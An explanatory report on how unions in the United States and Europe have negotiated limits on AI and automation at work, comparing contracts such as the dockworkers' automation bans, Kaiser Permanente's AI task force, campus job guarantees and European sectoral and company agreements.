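The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which negotiates for shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations, so a strike can close ports along two coasts at once. In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days. According to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), they returned after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, on condition that the two sides also settled their dispute over automation by 15 January. They settled it a week before the deadline.

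The contract runs until 30 September 2030. According to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, it covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports. That is far fewer than the number who struck.

Before the deal, the ILA had insisted that it would not accept automation or even semi-automation in any port operation, as The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6-year contract with accommodations for technology* recalls. The final text, USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, allows a good deal of semi-automation but contains three bans:

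- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers.
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.
- They may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical work.

The contract bans full automation but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban might not cover a machine that needs someone to press a button now and then. A separate clause closes much of this gap for the cranes that stack containers in the yard. Employers may run new ones remotely, but a union member must control the movement of the cargo. Each crane also needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number.

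Clerical work at a port includes recording which containers arrive, where they are and when they leave. It is unclear exactly which tools the ban on using AI for this work covers. The contract also requires employers to take any technology that affects clerks' jobs to a joint committee, and one of its examples is optical character recognition, which can read a container's number from an image. The committee would have little to discuss if the ban already covered every such tool, so the ban probably means that software may help clerks but not replace them. A terminal operator could ask to install number-reading cameras, but a clerk would still have to check every container passing through the gate, live rather than from a recording.

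#### How a port introduces other technology

An employer that wants to introduce other new technology has to complete a procedure before it buys anything:

1. It writes to the joint committee and the local unions, describing the technology, its effects and the proposed staffing.
2. The employer and the local unions have 120 days to negotiate, and they may test the technology for about a month during that time.
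3. If they cannot agree, the joint committee, with three members from each side, has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes within 30 days to an arbitrator, who must issue a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the arbitration.

If every stage takes as long as the contract allows, the procedure lasts about seven months, plus the time for arbitration. A company with several terminals has to repeat it at each one. The committee's co-chairs can waive it for minor changes that do not reduce staffing or hours.

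The union can therefore delay most technology but cannot veto it. The published contract is weaker than the account from Fortune's anonymous source, who said that ports would have to hire new workers whenever they modernised. The contract requires training and an agreement or ruling on staffing, but the template for the employer's letter lets the employer state that the technology will not create new work. The closest thing to a hiring rule is the minimum of one operator per yard crane.

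#### Finding and punishing breaches

Enforcement is unusually strong. Some union clerks get read-only access to the terminal's operating software to see who has entered or changed information. If it appears from the records that other people or technology are doing clerks' work, the local union can request an audit by an outside auditor chosen by both sides. The Hollywood unions have no comparable access to studios' computer systems.

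A terminal that has broken the technology rules owes $10,000 a day to a fund that pays bonuses to dockworkers. Over a year that comes to $3.65 million, roughly what 32 dockworkers earn working 40-hour weeks at the current top rate of $54 an hour. A terminal that replaced many more clerks than that could still save money. But if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the ILA may withhold labour despite the contract's no-strike clause.

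The ILA claimed "full protection against automation" when it announced the contract (*International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance officially sign historic six-year*), while Fortune (2025) reported that ports had gained more leeway to modernise. The contract's text supports Fortune's account, because it bans full automation but lets a terminal seek approval for machines that need fewer workers. The bans on full automation and remote ship cranes apply "during the term of this Master Contract", so employers could argue that they end in September 2030, even if most other terms stay in force while the two sides negotiate a new contract. The clerical ban does not contain this phrase.

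### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is a not-for-profit company that insures 12.9 million Americans and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. In August 2025, negotiators for the two sides agreed on AI terms that give these workers regular opportunities to comment on AI but almost no power to refuse it.

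The main account of the talks is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), by Kochan, Kelly and Minster, three researchers who sat in on them. Seventeen representatives from each side spent more than 150 hours discussing AI. They used interest-based bargaining, in which negotiators explain what they need and why before they propose terms. Some small groups asked ChatGPT to summarise each side's interests.

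#### When is "early"?

Everyone agreed that workers should have a say in new technology, but they disagreed about when. The unions wanted involvement from "inception", when somebody first decides what problem needs solving. Managers replied that Kaiser's regions and departments often buy technology separately and that some decisions are confidential. They thought that in some cases the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser began planning to introduce a tool. One manager warned that promising involvement at inception would lead to grievances, because nobody could say exactly when inception was.

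The difference could decide whether Kaiser buys a tool at all. Suppose too many patients are missing appointments. If receptionists are involved from the start, they might explain that patients can't get through to cancel by phone, and Kaiser might add phone lines. If Kaiser consults them only after choosing a reminder chatbot, they can improve the chatbot's messages but probably can't change Kaiser's decision to buy it.

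The final wording in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) leaves the argument unresolved. It promises to include employees' input in the technology's "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem. The dockworkers' contract sets a deadline that is much easier to check, because the employer must finish the procedure before making a purchase.

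#### A task force without a veto

The Kaiser agreement creates a task force of ten people, five from each side. The task force covers technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and may agree to review other large projects. Its members hear about planned AI tools, identify training needs and make recommendations. They may also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Nothing in the agreement lets them block a tool or requires Kaiser to follow their advice.

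The agreement also relies on Kaiser's roughly 3,500 unit-based teams, in which staff and managers from the same department meet regularly to improve how they work. The teams will get training in innovation and a better database for sharing ideas. A team on a hospital ward might suggest software that drafts discharge notes, and a team in another state could then see the idea and try it. The negotiators did not settle which regional body would sort these suggestions and pass them to the task force.

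Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance. But it gives this notice "per local practice", and disputes go through each local contract, so the value of this promise may vary by hospital.

The workers' strongest protection against AI is probably a much older agreement, which Kaiser and its unions negotiated early in the partnership they began in 1997. It protects workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. It is still in force, which helps explain why the negotiators said little about job losses.

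Kochan and colleagues call the AI terms a landmark and argue that staff who help choose and design a tool can catch flaws before they become expensive. They concede that the preamble, which sets out the agreement's values, establishes no clear, enforceable guardrails. Their access makes the account valuable, but they were not fully independent. Before the talks, Kochan had suggested the separate AI group to the unions and presented his framework for involving workers to both sides. Both sides could comment on a draft of the study. The study covers how the two sides reached the agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreement works.

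Relations between the two sides have since deteriorated. Talks over pay led to two strikes, one of which lasted at least four weeks, and Kaiser abandoned national bargaining for separate local talks. By 16 April 2026, workers had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The AI terms became an addendum to each local contract. They required the task force to be set up within 120 days of ratification, or by about mid-August, but in July Kochan and colleagues were still discussing who should sit on it. Kaiser and the Alliance had also agreed to meet about how to "reconstitute" their partnership. Because the task force can only make recommendations, it depends on that relationship far more than a ban would.

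#### What other Kaiser workers report

In July 2026, seven current and former Kaiser nurses who answer patients' calls described a much less cooperative employer to The Markup (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). They said managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. One said she had cut short a conversation with a woman who had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer, because she feared a lower performance score. Nurses also said Kaiser had tested AI that rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser denied using average call times to assess performance and said that people oversee its tools.

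The California Nurses Association, which represents 25,000 Kaiser nurses, including 1,000 in call centres, bargains separately from the Alliance. The Markup also interviewed Debru Carthan, a radiology worker who belongs to the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions. The Coalition, which has negotiated separately from the Alliance since 2018, says managers too often introduce AI without giving workers notice or getting their input.

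These complaints therefore cannot show that the Alliance's agreement has failed, but they give its members a reason to worry, because the nurses' contract already requires notice of new technology and their union says Kaiser sometimes fails to give it. The Alliance's task force needs the same kind of information. When the Alliance's negotiators asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used, managers said compiling one might not be feasible. Kaiser also declined to give The Markup a list.

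The nurses have had some success with little more than a right to be notified of new technology. They circulated a petition against the empathy tool, and Kaiser ended the test in November 2024, although managers said it might return. Their union says it also stopped a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the nurses who sit with confused patients. The union asks members to report any new technology they see, so it doesn't have to rely on Kaiser's notices.

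### Committees on campus

Universities have also favoured committees. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* (2026), a collection from the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining, which specialises in higher education, lists agreements at five four-year institutions: Miami University in Ohio, the University of Michigan, Oregon State, Brown and the City University of New York (CUNY). All five agreements send AI issues to talks between union and management representatives.

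These committees' powers vary. Oregon State's normally meets once a year. Miami's union can take a breach of its agreement to arbitration, but since the university mainly promised to discuss AI, an arbitrator might be able to order only a discussion. At Heartland Community College in Illinois, the committee can demand to see contracts with AI vendors and details of what data a tool collects, according to a collection of contract terms from the teachers' union AFT (2026). The Alliance did not get a comparable right to documents from Kaiser.

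The National Center warns that a union can lose its right to bargain over new technology by joining a committee. A university might argue, for example, that the union agreed to discuss AI in a committee instead of negotiating over it. Oregon State's agreement guards against this by expressly preserving the union's other rights, and Kaiser's provides that task force talks do not replace local bargaining.

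A contract that only requires discussion of AI can still delay its use. The faculty contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington state, requires the two sides to discuss AI. In *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, a National Education Association article, faculty union president Jason Eggerman says that someone checked the contract, and staff left new AI features in the colleges' course software switched off because nobody had discussed them. Eggerman has an interest in presenting the clause as a success, and administrators could presumably turn the features on after a discussion.

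The University of Michigan's librarians, archivists and curators won more specific terms. They may decide for themselves when AI is appropriate for their work, and the university needs an employee's written consent to copy their voice or likeness with AI. The consent requirement rests on the same principle as the actors' contract, but unlike that contract, the published clause sets no fee.

### Promises not to replace people

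Some teachers and journalists have won job guarantees. A few words in a guarantee about what caused the job loss may determine whether it protects anyone.

| Employer | What it promised | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University | No layoffs or reduced appointments | A "direct result" of using generative AI |
| Rowan College, New Jersey | No cut in the number of staff the union represents | "Based solely upon" the college's use of AI |
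| St. Paul public schools, Minnesota | No elimination of staff the union represents | An "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting generative AI |
| *The New Republic* magazine | No layoffs or pay cuts, and no AI in vacant positions | AI resulted in the layoff or pay cut, or filled the vacancy |

Suppose Eastern Illinois introduces an AI writing tutor. Students stop visiting the writing centre, and a year later the university lays off two of the centre's staff. The union would blame the tutor, and the university would blame falling demand. The phrase "direct result" gives the university a reasonable argument. St. Paul's wording might help the union if planners had predicted the fall in visits, but layoffs a year later may not count as "immediate".

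"Solely" is the easiest condition for an employer to escape, because the employer needs only one other reason for the cut, and a budget deficit will often provide one. But Rowan's contract also states, without the word "solely", that AI may not replace or displace staff or reduce anyone's basic workload. The college therefore seems to have more freedom to shrink its staff for mixed reasons than to give a current teacher's classes to a chatbot.

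The contract won by CUNY's union requires every course to have an instructor who holds an instructional staff position. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it prevents the university from offering a course taught only by a machine, whatever the university's reason. It doesn't stop CUNY from using AI to help one instructor teach more students. The union also tried and failed to protect professional staff who work outside classrooms. James Davis, the union's president, said he thought administrators did want to replace them.

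St. Paul's school district at first wanted to put off the subject of AI for five years, according to Leah VanDassor, president of the teachers' union. The final contract bars the district from disciplining or transferring teachers based solely on AI-generated data.

In journalism, NEA counts more than three dozen NewsGuild contracts with terms on AI. *The New Republic*'s contract is stricter than most of the campus agreements in one respect, because the magazine may not fill vacant positions with AI, though it could still leave them empty. The contract also lets journalists use generative AI as a "complementary tool" but not as the main means of creating their work. An editor would have to decide whether that allows a reporter to ask a chatbot for a draft and then rewrite half of it.

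#### Waiting for a contract in Pennsylvania

Franklin (2026) reports in *Professor Claude?* that unions at the University of Pittsburgh and Pennsylvania's state universities are seeking AI protections in new contracts. Pittsburgh's faculty union rallied before a bargaining session in September 2026.

A new union may have to wait a long time for protections it has already negotiated. The university's staff, represented by the United Steelworkers, reached a tentative agreement on an article called "Impact of Technology" in October 2025, but they were still negotiating their first contract on 24 November 2026, according to the University of Pittsburgh (2026). Tentative agreements normally take effect only with the whole contract, so staff have gone more than a year without a clause that both sides accept. Management rights are also still under negotiation, and a broad clause on them could undo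 some of the technology article's protections.

### Severance in Las Vegas

Casino workers in Las Vegas won compensation for jobs lost to technology. Under a contract the Culinary Workers Union negotiated in late 2023, employees get $2,000 for each year of service if "technology or AI" eliminates their job, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, a report from the Center for American Progress. A cook with 15 years of service would get $30,000.

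Severance makes automation more expensive but probably doesn't prevent much of it. If a casino saved, hypothetically, $60,000 a year by replacing that cook, it would recover the severance in six months. The fee for an actor's digital replica is harder to absorb because the studio pays it for each day of work the replica replaces. Severance also protects new employees least, since replacing someone hired a year ago would cost the casino only $2,000 in severance.

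The hospitality industry has since gone further in negotiating over technology across whole companies. Kochan and colleagues point to agreements between the union UNITE HERE and major hotel and casino operators. Another agreement, with the catering company Aramark, gives local unions a framework for negotiating over technology at convention centres and ballparks. These agreements spread terms between workplaces, so each local union doesn't have to negotiate from scratch.

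### Drivers and call-centre agents

Some of the firmest limits concern surveillance. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS bans cameras that record drivers inside their cabs. UPS also can't discipline a driver based solely on GPS or similar tracking data unless the driver was dishonest, and misremembering what the tracker recorded doesn't by itself count as dishonesty.

The contract also requires UPS to notify the Teamsters well before it introduces technology that would significantly change the work, and a joint committee reviews the plans. Union members get to do any new work the technology creates that replaces or changes their old work. A package sorter whose job disappears might have a claim to a job overseeing the sorting machine, although there may be fewer of these jobs than there were sorting jobs.

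Call-centre agents have won limits on monitoring too, despite having few of Hollywood's advantages. According to the Center for American Progress, contracts from the past 30 years between the Communications Workers of America and companies such as AT&T and Verizon limit how many calls managers can monitor and prevent the companies from using recordings to punish employees. Kaiser's call-centre nurses want similar protection and could use these contracts as precedents. But these rules govern how a company supervises its agents and would not stop it from replacing them with a chatbot.

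### Which limits recur

The most common terms are notice and consultation, which appear both on their own and alongside stronger terms. The table lists the strongest term in each case and how the union can enforce it.

| Workers | Strongest term on technology | Kind of clause | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | No AI for clerical work | Prohibition | Audits, and a right to stop work if a terminal denies a violation |
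| UPS drivers | No recording cameras in cabs | Prohibition | Normally grievance and arbitration |
| Kaiser workers in the Alliance | Older protection from layoffs caused by new technology | Job guarantee | Depends on the contract |
| Eastern Illinois University staff | No layoffs directly caused by generative AI | Job guarantee | Normally grievance and arbitration |
| *New Republic* journalists | No layoffs or filling of vacancies with AI | Job guarantee | Normally grievance and arbitration |
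| Las Vegas casino workers | $2,000 per year of service | Payment after the job is lost | Normally grievance and arbitration |

The dockworkers' terms suggest that workers can win strong limits on AI without having a valuable face or voice. A port clerk's contract bans AI from doing her job, while film studios may still use AI to generate scripts. She does share two of the actors' advantages, because her employers bargain together and a strike quickly stops their business. UPS drivers can also disrupt deliveries across the country. An insurance clerk with no union, whose employer could keep selling policies during a walkout, has neither advantage.

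The bans also cover specific tasks and machines, which makes them easier to negotiate and enforce than a general limit on AI. A UPS driver can see whether her cab has a camera, but university staff have to prove why someone lost a job, and Kaiser's workers may not know which AI tools the company uses.

These terms are probably better than what most unions have. Unions publicise the clauses they win more than the proposals they drop, and several of these contracts attracted attention because they were unusual.

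## What happens where agreements cover whole sectors or countries?

In several European countries, unions and employers have signed agreements on AI covering an industry or the whole economy. Most call for employers to share information and train staff, and an Irish one commits unions to help introduce AI. The firmest European limits tend to come from agreements with a single company, or from laws that give staff representatives a say over monitoring.

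### Spain's national agreement

Spain offers the most direct test of whether limits on AI can spread beyond one industry. In May 2023 the union confederations CCOO and UGT and the employers' organisations CEOE and CEPYME signed the fifth Agreement for Employment and Collective Bargaining (V AENC). It ran until the end of 2025 and set out principles on AI for negotiators in every industry.

Spain's *V Acuerdo para el Empleo y la Negociación Colectiva* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) says AI at work should be safe, transparent and under human control. Under the agreement, companies should give workers' representatives clear information about any AI they use in hiring, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, and guarantee that it does not discriminate. The agreement also calls for sectoral and company negotiators to set procedures for telling representatives in advance about digital projects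 and their likely effects on jobs.

These principles do not bind individual employers. The agreement's opening chapter describes its contents as criteria, guidelines and recommendations. Only the four signatories take on obligations, mainly to encourage their member organisations to follow the guidance. If sectoral negotiators ignore it, a monitoring committee with three people from each signatory can offer to mediate, but it has no power to insert an AI clause. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa told WageIndicator that the framework requires all new agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation, but the text doesn't support that.

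The principle of human control also leaves a lot for lower-level negotiators to work out. The labour law scholar Salvador del Rey Guanter argues that the principle is technically hard to apply to the most advanced systems (del Rey Guanter (2025), in *El impacto de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*). A manager can approve every dismissal that software recommends without being able to tell why it chose those people. Rights to an explanation, a review or a correction would help, but del Rey Guanter found that Spanish agreements still largely lack them.

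### What Spanish negotiators did with it

The official statistics show little sign that more agreements began to regulate technology after 2023, as they should have if the V AENC had changed what lower-level negotiators do. Eurofound's figure for 2023 is 110 agreements out of 1,773. The comparable figure for 2025, from the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Estadística de Convenios Colectivos de Trabajo*, is 67 out of 1,017. Both counts cover new technology in general. For AI in particular, Díez Prat and Goux Corredera, in *Estudio de la negociación colectiva en IA y digitalización*, searched Spain's register of agreements for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm".

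| What the count covers | Period | Agreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of new technology | 2023 | 110 of 1,773 | 6.2% |
| Introduction of new technology | 2025, provisional | 67 of 1,017 | 6.6% |
| AI or algorithms | 2022–24 | 20 of 4,917 | 0.4% |

The 2025 figure will probably change, because many agreements reach the register late. The ministry's count for 2024 rose from 1,025 to 1,429 over the following year. The official figures also come from a form that negotiators fill in themselves, so they may include clauses on tablets or time clocks. Still, a rise from 6.2% to 6.6% is hard to reconcile with a large increase in new clauses. In its proposals for a successor agreement, CCOO (2025) acknowledged that negotiators had not been able to develop much of the V AENC fully in their own agreements.

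Technology provisions cover a slightly larger share of workers than of agreements. According to Eurofound, the 110 agreements from 2023 that deal with technology covered 505,747 employees. That is about 11% of the 4.4 million workers under agreements signed that year, so larger agreements seem more likely to include such provisions.

Many agreements do not mention AI. Among these, Tascón López (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial en la negociación colectiva*, lists national agreements for the sugar industry, pharmacies and private schools, and company agreements at employers such as Danone. Several of these predate the V AENC, but the supermarket chain Mercadona published its agreement nine months after the V AENC was signed. Tascón López suggests that some negotiators still see AI as remote from their work. He finds that others merely repeat the law, while a growing number add new rights.

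#### Banks, lenders and document managers

The finance industry began bargaining over AI earlier than most. By February 2025, Eurofound had identified AI clauses in Spain's sectoral agreements for banking, credit institutions, insurance and insurance brokerage. These and similar Spanish clauses mainly guard against indiscriminate use of algorithms and require openness about AI decisions that affect working conditions. Some agreements add training or job guarantees.

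The agreement for specialist credit companies gives employees a right not to face decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows it, and lets them ask a person designated by the company to step in. The company must also tell staff representatives what data an algorithm uses, how it works and how the company evaluates its results. But the wording limits this duty to personnel decisions that rest exclusively on digital models, with no human involvement.

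If a lender's software ranks 50 employees for redundancy and a manager approves the list in ten minutes, the lender could argue that the sectoral clause doesn't require it to explain the software, because a person took part. The Riders Law of 2021 covers algorithms that affect such decisions whether or not a manager is involved. So the clause applies in fewer cases than the law that already existed, though it does specify what an explanation must contain.

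A much smaller sectoral agreement goes further. It covers people who manage information and documents in Gipuzkoa, a province in the Basque Country, and requires "meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions. The employer must disclose how much weight an algorithm gives each factor and give the workers' committee enough detail to check that a person really took part. The employer must also pay for an outside audit by a firm that it chooses jointly with the committee.

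The audit in Gipuzkoa would have somebody independent assess the algorithm. Euronews reports that unions do not have the money to hire experts on algorithms, and 60% of the union officials who answered Brunnerová and colleagues wanted to bargain for the right to advice from an outside data expert. Without such help, a lender's staff may receive an explanation of an algorithm that nobody on their side can assess.

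#### A national pact

Spain may soon try again at national level. In September 2026 the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said the government would start talks on AI with unions and employers within weeks (El Español, *El Gobierno negociará con sindicatos y patronal un "gran pacto nacional"*, 2026). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez then announced he would seek a countrywide agreement (Europa Press, *Sánchez presenta el 'Plan IA360' y convocará a los agentes sociales*, 2026).

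This pact could be stronger than the V AENC because the government is involved and can propose laws that bind every employer. The Riders Law similarly began as a deal between the government and the four organisations that later signed the V AENC.

### Belgium's rule from 1983

Belgium has a binding national rule that can cover AI without mentioning it. Collective Agreement No. 39, signed in December 1983, requires an employer that decides to invest in new technology to inform and consult its staff representatives if the technology will have significant collective effects on jobs, the organisation of work or working conditions.

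Imagine that a Belgian insurer decides to buy an AI system that reads claims and recommends payments. Its 60 claims handlers would spend less time on routine cases. If the effects count as significant, the insurer has to do two things:

1. It gives the representatives written information about what the system is, why the company wants it and what its social consequences will be.
2. It consults them about job prospects, staffing, health and safety, training and any measures it plans for the people affected.

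The representatives might persuade the insurer to retrain 20 handlers for complicated claims. If they fail, these duties don't prevent the insurer from going ahead.

No. 39 has lasted because it describes the effects of technology, so it can apply to a chatbot in a way that a 1983 clause about mainframe computers could not. This weakens the argument employers made in British Columbia that AI changes too quickly for contract language.

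Its general wording also leaves gaps. The duty begins when an employer decides to invest, and by then the representatives may have little chance of changing the decision. If the AI arrives as an update to software that the insurer already pays for, there may be no investment decision to discuss. An employer that introduces ten small tools over two years could argue that none of them has significant collective effects on its own.

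Belgian negotiators have started to build on the old rule, No. 39. In 2024, negotiators in banking and insurance agreed clauses that refer to it and emphasise AI training through the industries' training funds. They also drew on joint statements by European unions and employers in the two sectors.

### New jobs and named tools in Italy

In April 2024, Italian negotiators amended a national agreement that spans several industries. Eurofound reports that they extended it to new kinds of business, including design companies, car repair workshops and firms that work with AI. They also recognised a need for new jobs, such as managers who coordinate the introduction of AI and experts in AI ethics. The people in these jobs should assess AI's possible effects on a company and reduce the risk that it replaces workers. The negotiators also emphasised retraining, partly through vouchers from a body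 that unions and employers run jointly.

An ethics expert could change how a company uses AI if managers listen. But the expert works for the company, and the terms Eurofound describes do not let the expert or the union veto a system. A company could hire an expert, offer its bookkeepers a course and still automate most of their work.

Italy's contact-centre agreements are more specific. Dedden says they name technologies such as chatbots and scheduling algorithms and set clear rules for each. She thinks this makes the risks easier to anticipate, particularly in an industry where AI has raised both productivity and stress. She promotes such clauses professionally, but her argument is sensible, because workers can tell more easily whether their employer has introduced a chatbot than whether it has respected "human-centred innovation".

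However, a rule that names a specific tool, such as text chatbots, may not cover an AI that answers the phone, and the union might have to wait until the next negotiation to add it. Belgium's rule would cover both, but it would require only information and consultation.

Italian law also helps unions negotiate over monitoring. Brunnerová and colleagues explain that employers can use monitoring equipment only for certain purposes, such as safety, and that a union or works council must approve it first. Partesa, a subsidiary of the brewer Heineken, therefore needed an agreement before it could use a smartphone app that checked whether drivers followed the rules and responded to their conduct and emotional state. It reached one with two unions in 2018.

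### Ireland's promise to cooperate

An agreement can cover a large workforce and mention AI without limiting its use. According to Eurofound, Ireland's Public Service Agreement for 2024–2026 calls for cooperation when public bodies change how they work or move services online. This includes making the most of AI, data analytics and software that automates routine office work. The government and the public service unions also acknowledge in the agreement that the country's competitiveness depends on how well it adapts to AI.

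The clause could help the employer. If a department brought in AI to process benefit claims and staff refused to work with it, managers could point out that the staff's unions had promised to cooperate.

A promise like this isn't necessarily a bad bargain for workers, since a union can trade cooperation for something it values more. But the number of agreements mentioning AI is a poor measure of how far unions have limited it. That count would include the Irish agreement, which covers a great many workers but commits the union to cooperation.

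### Germany's works councils

In Germany, the strongest right over AI at work is the works council's statutory power to withhold consent to monitoring devices. This power can also give the council influence over tools whose main purpose is not monitoring. Suppose a company wants an AI assistant that drafts emails and also records how many each employee sends. The council can refuse consent to the recording, though it has no veto over the drafting. If the supplier cannot switch the recording off, the company has to negotiate before it can use the assistant. The council might ask for a promise that managers will never use the data in appraisals. If talks fail, the conciliation committee decides. The council also has the right to bring in an AI expert, which helps because representatives may not realise what the assistant records.

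At IBM, a group-level works council has negotiated conditions for introducing, operating and expanding IT systems, including AI. Conditions like these can cover tools that don't exist yet, so the council doesn't need a new agreement for each one.

Deutsche Telekom and its group works council chose a statement of principle, the "Manifesto for the use of AI", which prohibits AI systems from harming employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. The prohibition is very general, so a call-centre worker who blames an AI scheduling tool for her insomnia would have to show that the tool caused it. A breach of a specific rule, such as a ban on night shifts, would be easier to show because it would appear in the rota.

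Surveys of unions probably miss much of this activity. Brunnerová and colleagues found only eight German agreements with AI clauses, but some of the officials they surveyed said that works councils handle AI in company agreements. These terms usually stay within one company. A council at a rival firm has the same legal right and can ask for the same terms, but it has to negotiate them itself, and at a firm without a council there is nobody to ask for them.

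### Company agreements in France and Denmark

Sectoral agreements cover most French employees, yet the best evidence on AI bargaining in France concerns individual companies. In the study Eurofound cites, the National Conservatory of Arts and Crafts found 331 paragraphs that mention AI across 242 company agreements. That is about 1.4 per agreement, so AI is seldom the main subject. The share of company agreements that mention AI doubled between 2018 and 2023.

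Nearly a quarter of the agreements are at information and communications companies, and these focus on training and competition. In finance and insurance, negotiators are more concerned about AI replacing staff. Manufacturing and transport agreements tend to treat AI as a continuation of familiar automation.

About 35% of the agreements that mention AI deal with employment, compared with about 4% of all company agreements from the same period. This suggests that French negotiators link AI to job losses, but it doesn't show that they have prevented any. An agreement might mention AI only to explain why a company expects to need fewer accountants.

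One of Europe's most detailed agreements on algorithms covers a single Danish company. In 2024, Denmark's largest union, 3F, signed an agreement known as Hilfr2 with Hilfr, an online platform for booking cleaners. All of Hilfr's cleaners now count as employees rather than self-employed contractors, so the collective agreement protects them when software assigns or evaluates their work.

Hilfr also accepts full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions. If the app stops offering a cleaner the best-paid jobs, Hilfr has to explain and justify the decision. Workers can challenge such decisions through Denmark's system for resolving labour disputes.

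Cleaners who work alone in other people's homes rarely meet one another, so the agreement lets 3F put a link on the platform to a "digital clubhouse". They can use it to get advice, elect representatives and discuss their conditions without the company watching. This may matter as much as the rules on algorithms, because a cleaner who gets fewer jobs might blame herself if she can't compare notes with others and look for a pattern.

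Eurofound expects Hilfr2 to inspire other agreements. For now, a cleaner on a rival platform gets nothing from it.

### Do wider agreements contain weaker clauses?

Across these countries, the agreements that reach the most workers do tend to ask the least of employers.

| Agreement | Reach | Main term on AI or new technology | What it asks of an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's V AENC | All industries | Human control, and information about AI in personnel decisions | Nothing directly, because it is guidance |
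| Belgium's Agreement No. 39 | All industries | Written information and consultation | To explain and listen |
| Italy's agreement of April 2024 | Several industries | Training and new AI roles | Mainly to prepare staff |
| Ireland's Public Service Agreement | Public service | Cooperation with AI | Little, since unions make the main promise |
| Spain's credit companies | One national sector | A person can step in if staff dispute a fully automated decision | To provide a reviewer |
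| Gipuzkoa document managers | One occupation in one province | Meaningful human involvement and an outside audit | To prove that a person took part |
| Hilfr2 | One company | Responsibility for algorithmic decisions | To justify decisions that workers challenge |

None of the four widest agreements would let workers stop an employer from using a particular AI system, partly because their negotiators expect others to fill in the details. The V AENC's preamble describes thousands of sectoral and company negotiations that will have to put its commitments into practice. Leaving the details to others can work, but the Spanish counts suggest that few sectoral and company negotiators have supplied them.

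Employers may also prefer to keep firm commitments local. In Luxembourg, unions have proposed a cross-industry agreement on AI, but the union confederation OGBL believes employers are unenthusiastic and would rather move bargaining from the national and sectoral levels to individual companies.

Negotiators at one company can also write rules that would make no sense elsewhere and that a national agreement could hardly specify. The agreement at Vectalia Lujua Txorierri Mungialdea, a Spanish company, lists in order the factors that an algorithm must use to plan routes for picking up staff. In Britain, the delivery company Hermes agreed in 2019 to change its automated payment system so that drivers would always receive at least the minimum wage, and gave them a way to contest decisions made by technology.

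The comparison is biased, however, because researchers and unions pick out the best company agreements, such as Hilfr2, as examples. The strongest clauses may be in company agreements, but a typical company agreement seems to have no AI clause. In Díez Prat and Goux Corredera's count, 1.6% of Spain's national sectoral agreements mentioned AI or algorithms, against 0.9% of company agreements. The company figure may be too high, because the study probably classed many company agreements as regional sectoral ones. It counts 2,626 regional sectoral agreements, none of which mentions AI, but the ministry recorded only 1,141 agreements of any kind above company level in those years.

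Some clauses in company agreements are also weak. Acciona Mobility's agreement in Spain creates a committee of up to six people to explain the company's algorithms in simple terms and help resolve disputes, but it rules out ever sharing the source code.

The best evidence that broad agreements can set firm limits on AI comes from the United States. The dockworkers' contract covers employers at 14 ports and bans AI from clerical work, and the Hollywood agreements bind all the major studios. Both are much broader than a company agreement and stricter than most of the European agreements. But each covers a single industry in which a strike can quickly stop the employers' business. Agreements spanning several industries have so far produced only general limits.

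Weak clauses can still be worth having because they can cover many workers. The average Spanish agreement above company level signed in 2025 covered about 10,400 workers, compared with 198 for the average company agreement. An information clause in one sectoral agreement of that size would cover about as many workers as outside audits won in 53 average company agreements.

Those 10,400 workers benefit only if somebody receives the information and can act on it. Tascón López notes that many Spanish workplaces have no elected representatives, so the legal duty to explain algorithms to them does not apply there. A sectoral clause that relies on the same representatives would have the same gap. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation that studies these agreements with UNI Europa, told WageIndicator that even the best agreement on AI is worthless if management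 ignores it. He wants works councils to have more resources to monitor compliance.

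## Can negotiated limits cross national borders?

Negotiated limits on AI can extend across borders, but they usually lose legal force when they do. European unions and employers have agreed on principles for the whole continent, and a few multinationals have signed AI agreements that cover their staff worldwide. Workers would find most of these agreements much harder to enforce than a national contract. Companies can also move work to countries without such limits, and some of the people who prepare data for AI already work outside the agreements that cover its users.

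### Why an agreement stops at the border

A collective agreement depends on the law of a particular country. That law makes the contract binding and sets out how courts or arbitrators enforce it and when workers may strike for a better one. Suppose a software company has offices in Munich and Manila. Its German works council can refuse consent to a program that counts keystrokes, but only for staff in Germany. Employees in Manila would need a separate limit under Philippine law.

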